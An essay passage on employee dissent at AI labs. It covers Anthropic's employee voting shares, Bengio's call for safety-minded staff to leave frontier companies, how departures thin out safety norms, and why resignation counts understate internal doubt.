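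Anthropic's stock market flotation gave employees another possible way to express disagreement. In its registration statement, the company created Class E shares for all employees except the co-founders. These shares carry no economic rights, and employees can use them to vote only on "certain limited matters". They don't give staff control of the company. The co-founders hold a separate share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors.

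Even a limited vote makes hiring a matter of governance, because an interviewer who passes a candidate is also admitting a voter. Anthropic has grown so fast that, if every employee had one equal vote, its 2026 recruits could outvote everyone who was there before them. If the culture interview favours people who agree with Anthropic's strategy, the founders will have chosen an electorate that rarely challenges them. If it selects only for concern about safety, the same votes could become a modest check on both founders and stockholders. A safety-minded employee who resigns would presumably lose her vote, which gives her another reason to stay.

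### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks lab staff who prioritize safety should leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work at the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits he once believed whatever let him continue work he loved, and suspects that lab researchers may be doing the same. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

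Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay at the labs, especially their information and resources. He also has a stake in whether staff leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI, and tells his readers that it needs people like them.

The main objection to his call is that the people who left would be the ones who pass on the norms. Hirschman had the same worry about the railways. A lab would lose its most careful interviewers and mentors, while the engineers who had never been much concerned would stay.

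In the earlier example of dilution, growth reduced the share of a lab's staff who held a safety norm to 64%. If a tenth of the staff who held the norm then left, and the lab replaced them with recruits of whom half held it, the share would fall only to 61%. If a quarter left, it would fall to 56%. But these figures understate the damage if the people who leave are the veterans who teach others, because newcomers would have fewer people to learn the norm from.

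Bengio could answer that a norm isn't worth preserving if it never stops a dangerous model. The case for staying therefore depends largely on whether safety staff can change decisions. OpenAI's safety committee reportedly asked for delays twice and got them, which is a reason for some people to stay. An evaluator who can block a launch has a better case for staying than a researcher whose findings managers routinely ignore. That researcher may also be giving the lab an undeserved reputation for care.

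Hirschman saw how hard this is to judge from inside. When an organization's failures harm everyone, quitting doesn't protect the person who quits, so she may feel she has to stay and prevent the worst, and feel this more strongly as things get worse. He had in mind American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts and learned to discount them. A safety researcher could avoid this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and telling her manager. She would then have some of the leverage OpenAI's staff had in 2023, though far less if she acted alone.

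### Dissent that nobody sees

The number of these episodes doesn't show whether one lab tolerates dissent better than another, because it doesn't account for how many people had serious doubts. Suppose two labs each have five public resignations in a year. If ten people had serious doubts at the first lab and 500 did at the second, then half of the doubters resigned at the first and only 1% at the second.

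Even a petition gives only a rough idea of how many people agree with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together had about 15,800 employees at last report, so the 1,171 signatories in July would be about 7% of them, or less if some worked elsewhere. Employees who didn't sign may not have disagreed with the statement. Some may never have seen it, and others may have thought it too weak.

A strict values interview doesn't make it easier to tell why a lab's staff stay silent. They may agree with their leaders, have won their arguments privately, be afraid, or be waiting for shares to vest. People who can afford to quit are more likely to do it publicly, and those who leave quietly for a competitor seldom explain why.

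The labs also differ in much besides whom they hire, so nobody could isolate the effect of a mission screen from so few cases. DeepMind's British staff can ask a government body for a union ballot, and they answer to a large parent company with military customers. OpenAI had a fight over its leadership. Anthropic's leaders have themselves refused some military uses, which left their staff with less to protest about. Reporters also watch Anthropic closely, so a resignation there is more likely to make the news.

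Labs could publish better evidence by reporting each year how many safety concerns staff raised, how many led to a changed test or a delayed launch, and how many of the people who raised them still worked at the lab a year later. Large developers in California already have to collect some of this information for their directors.
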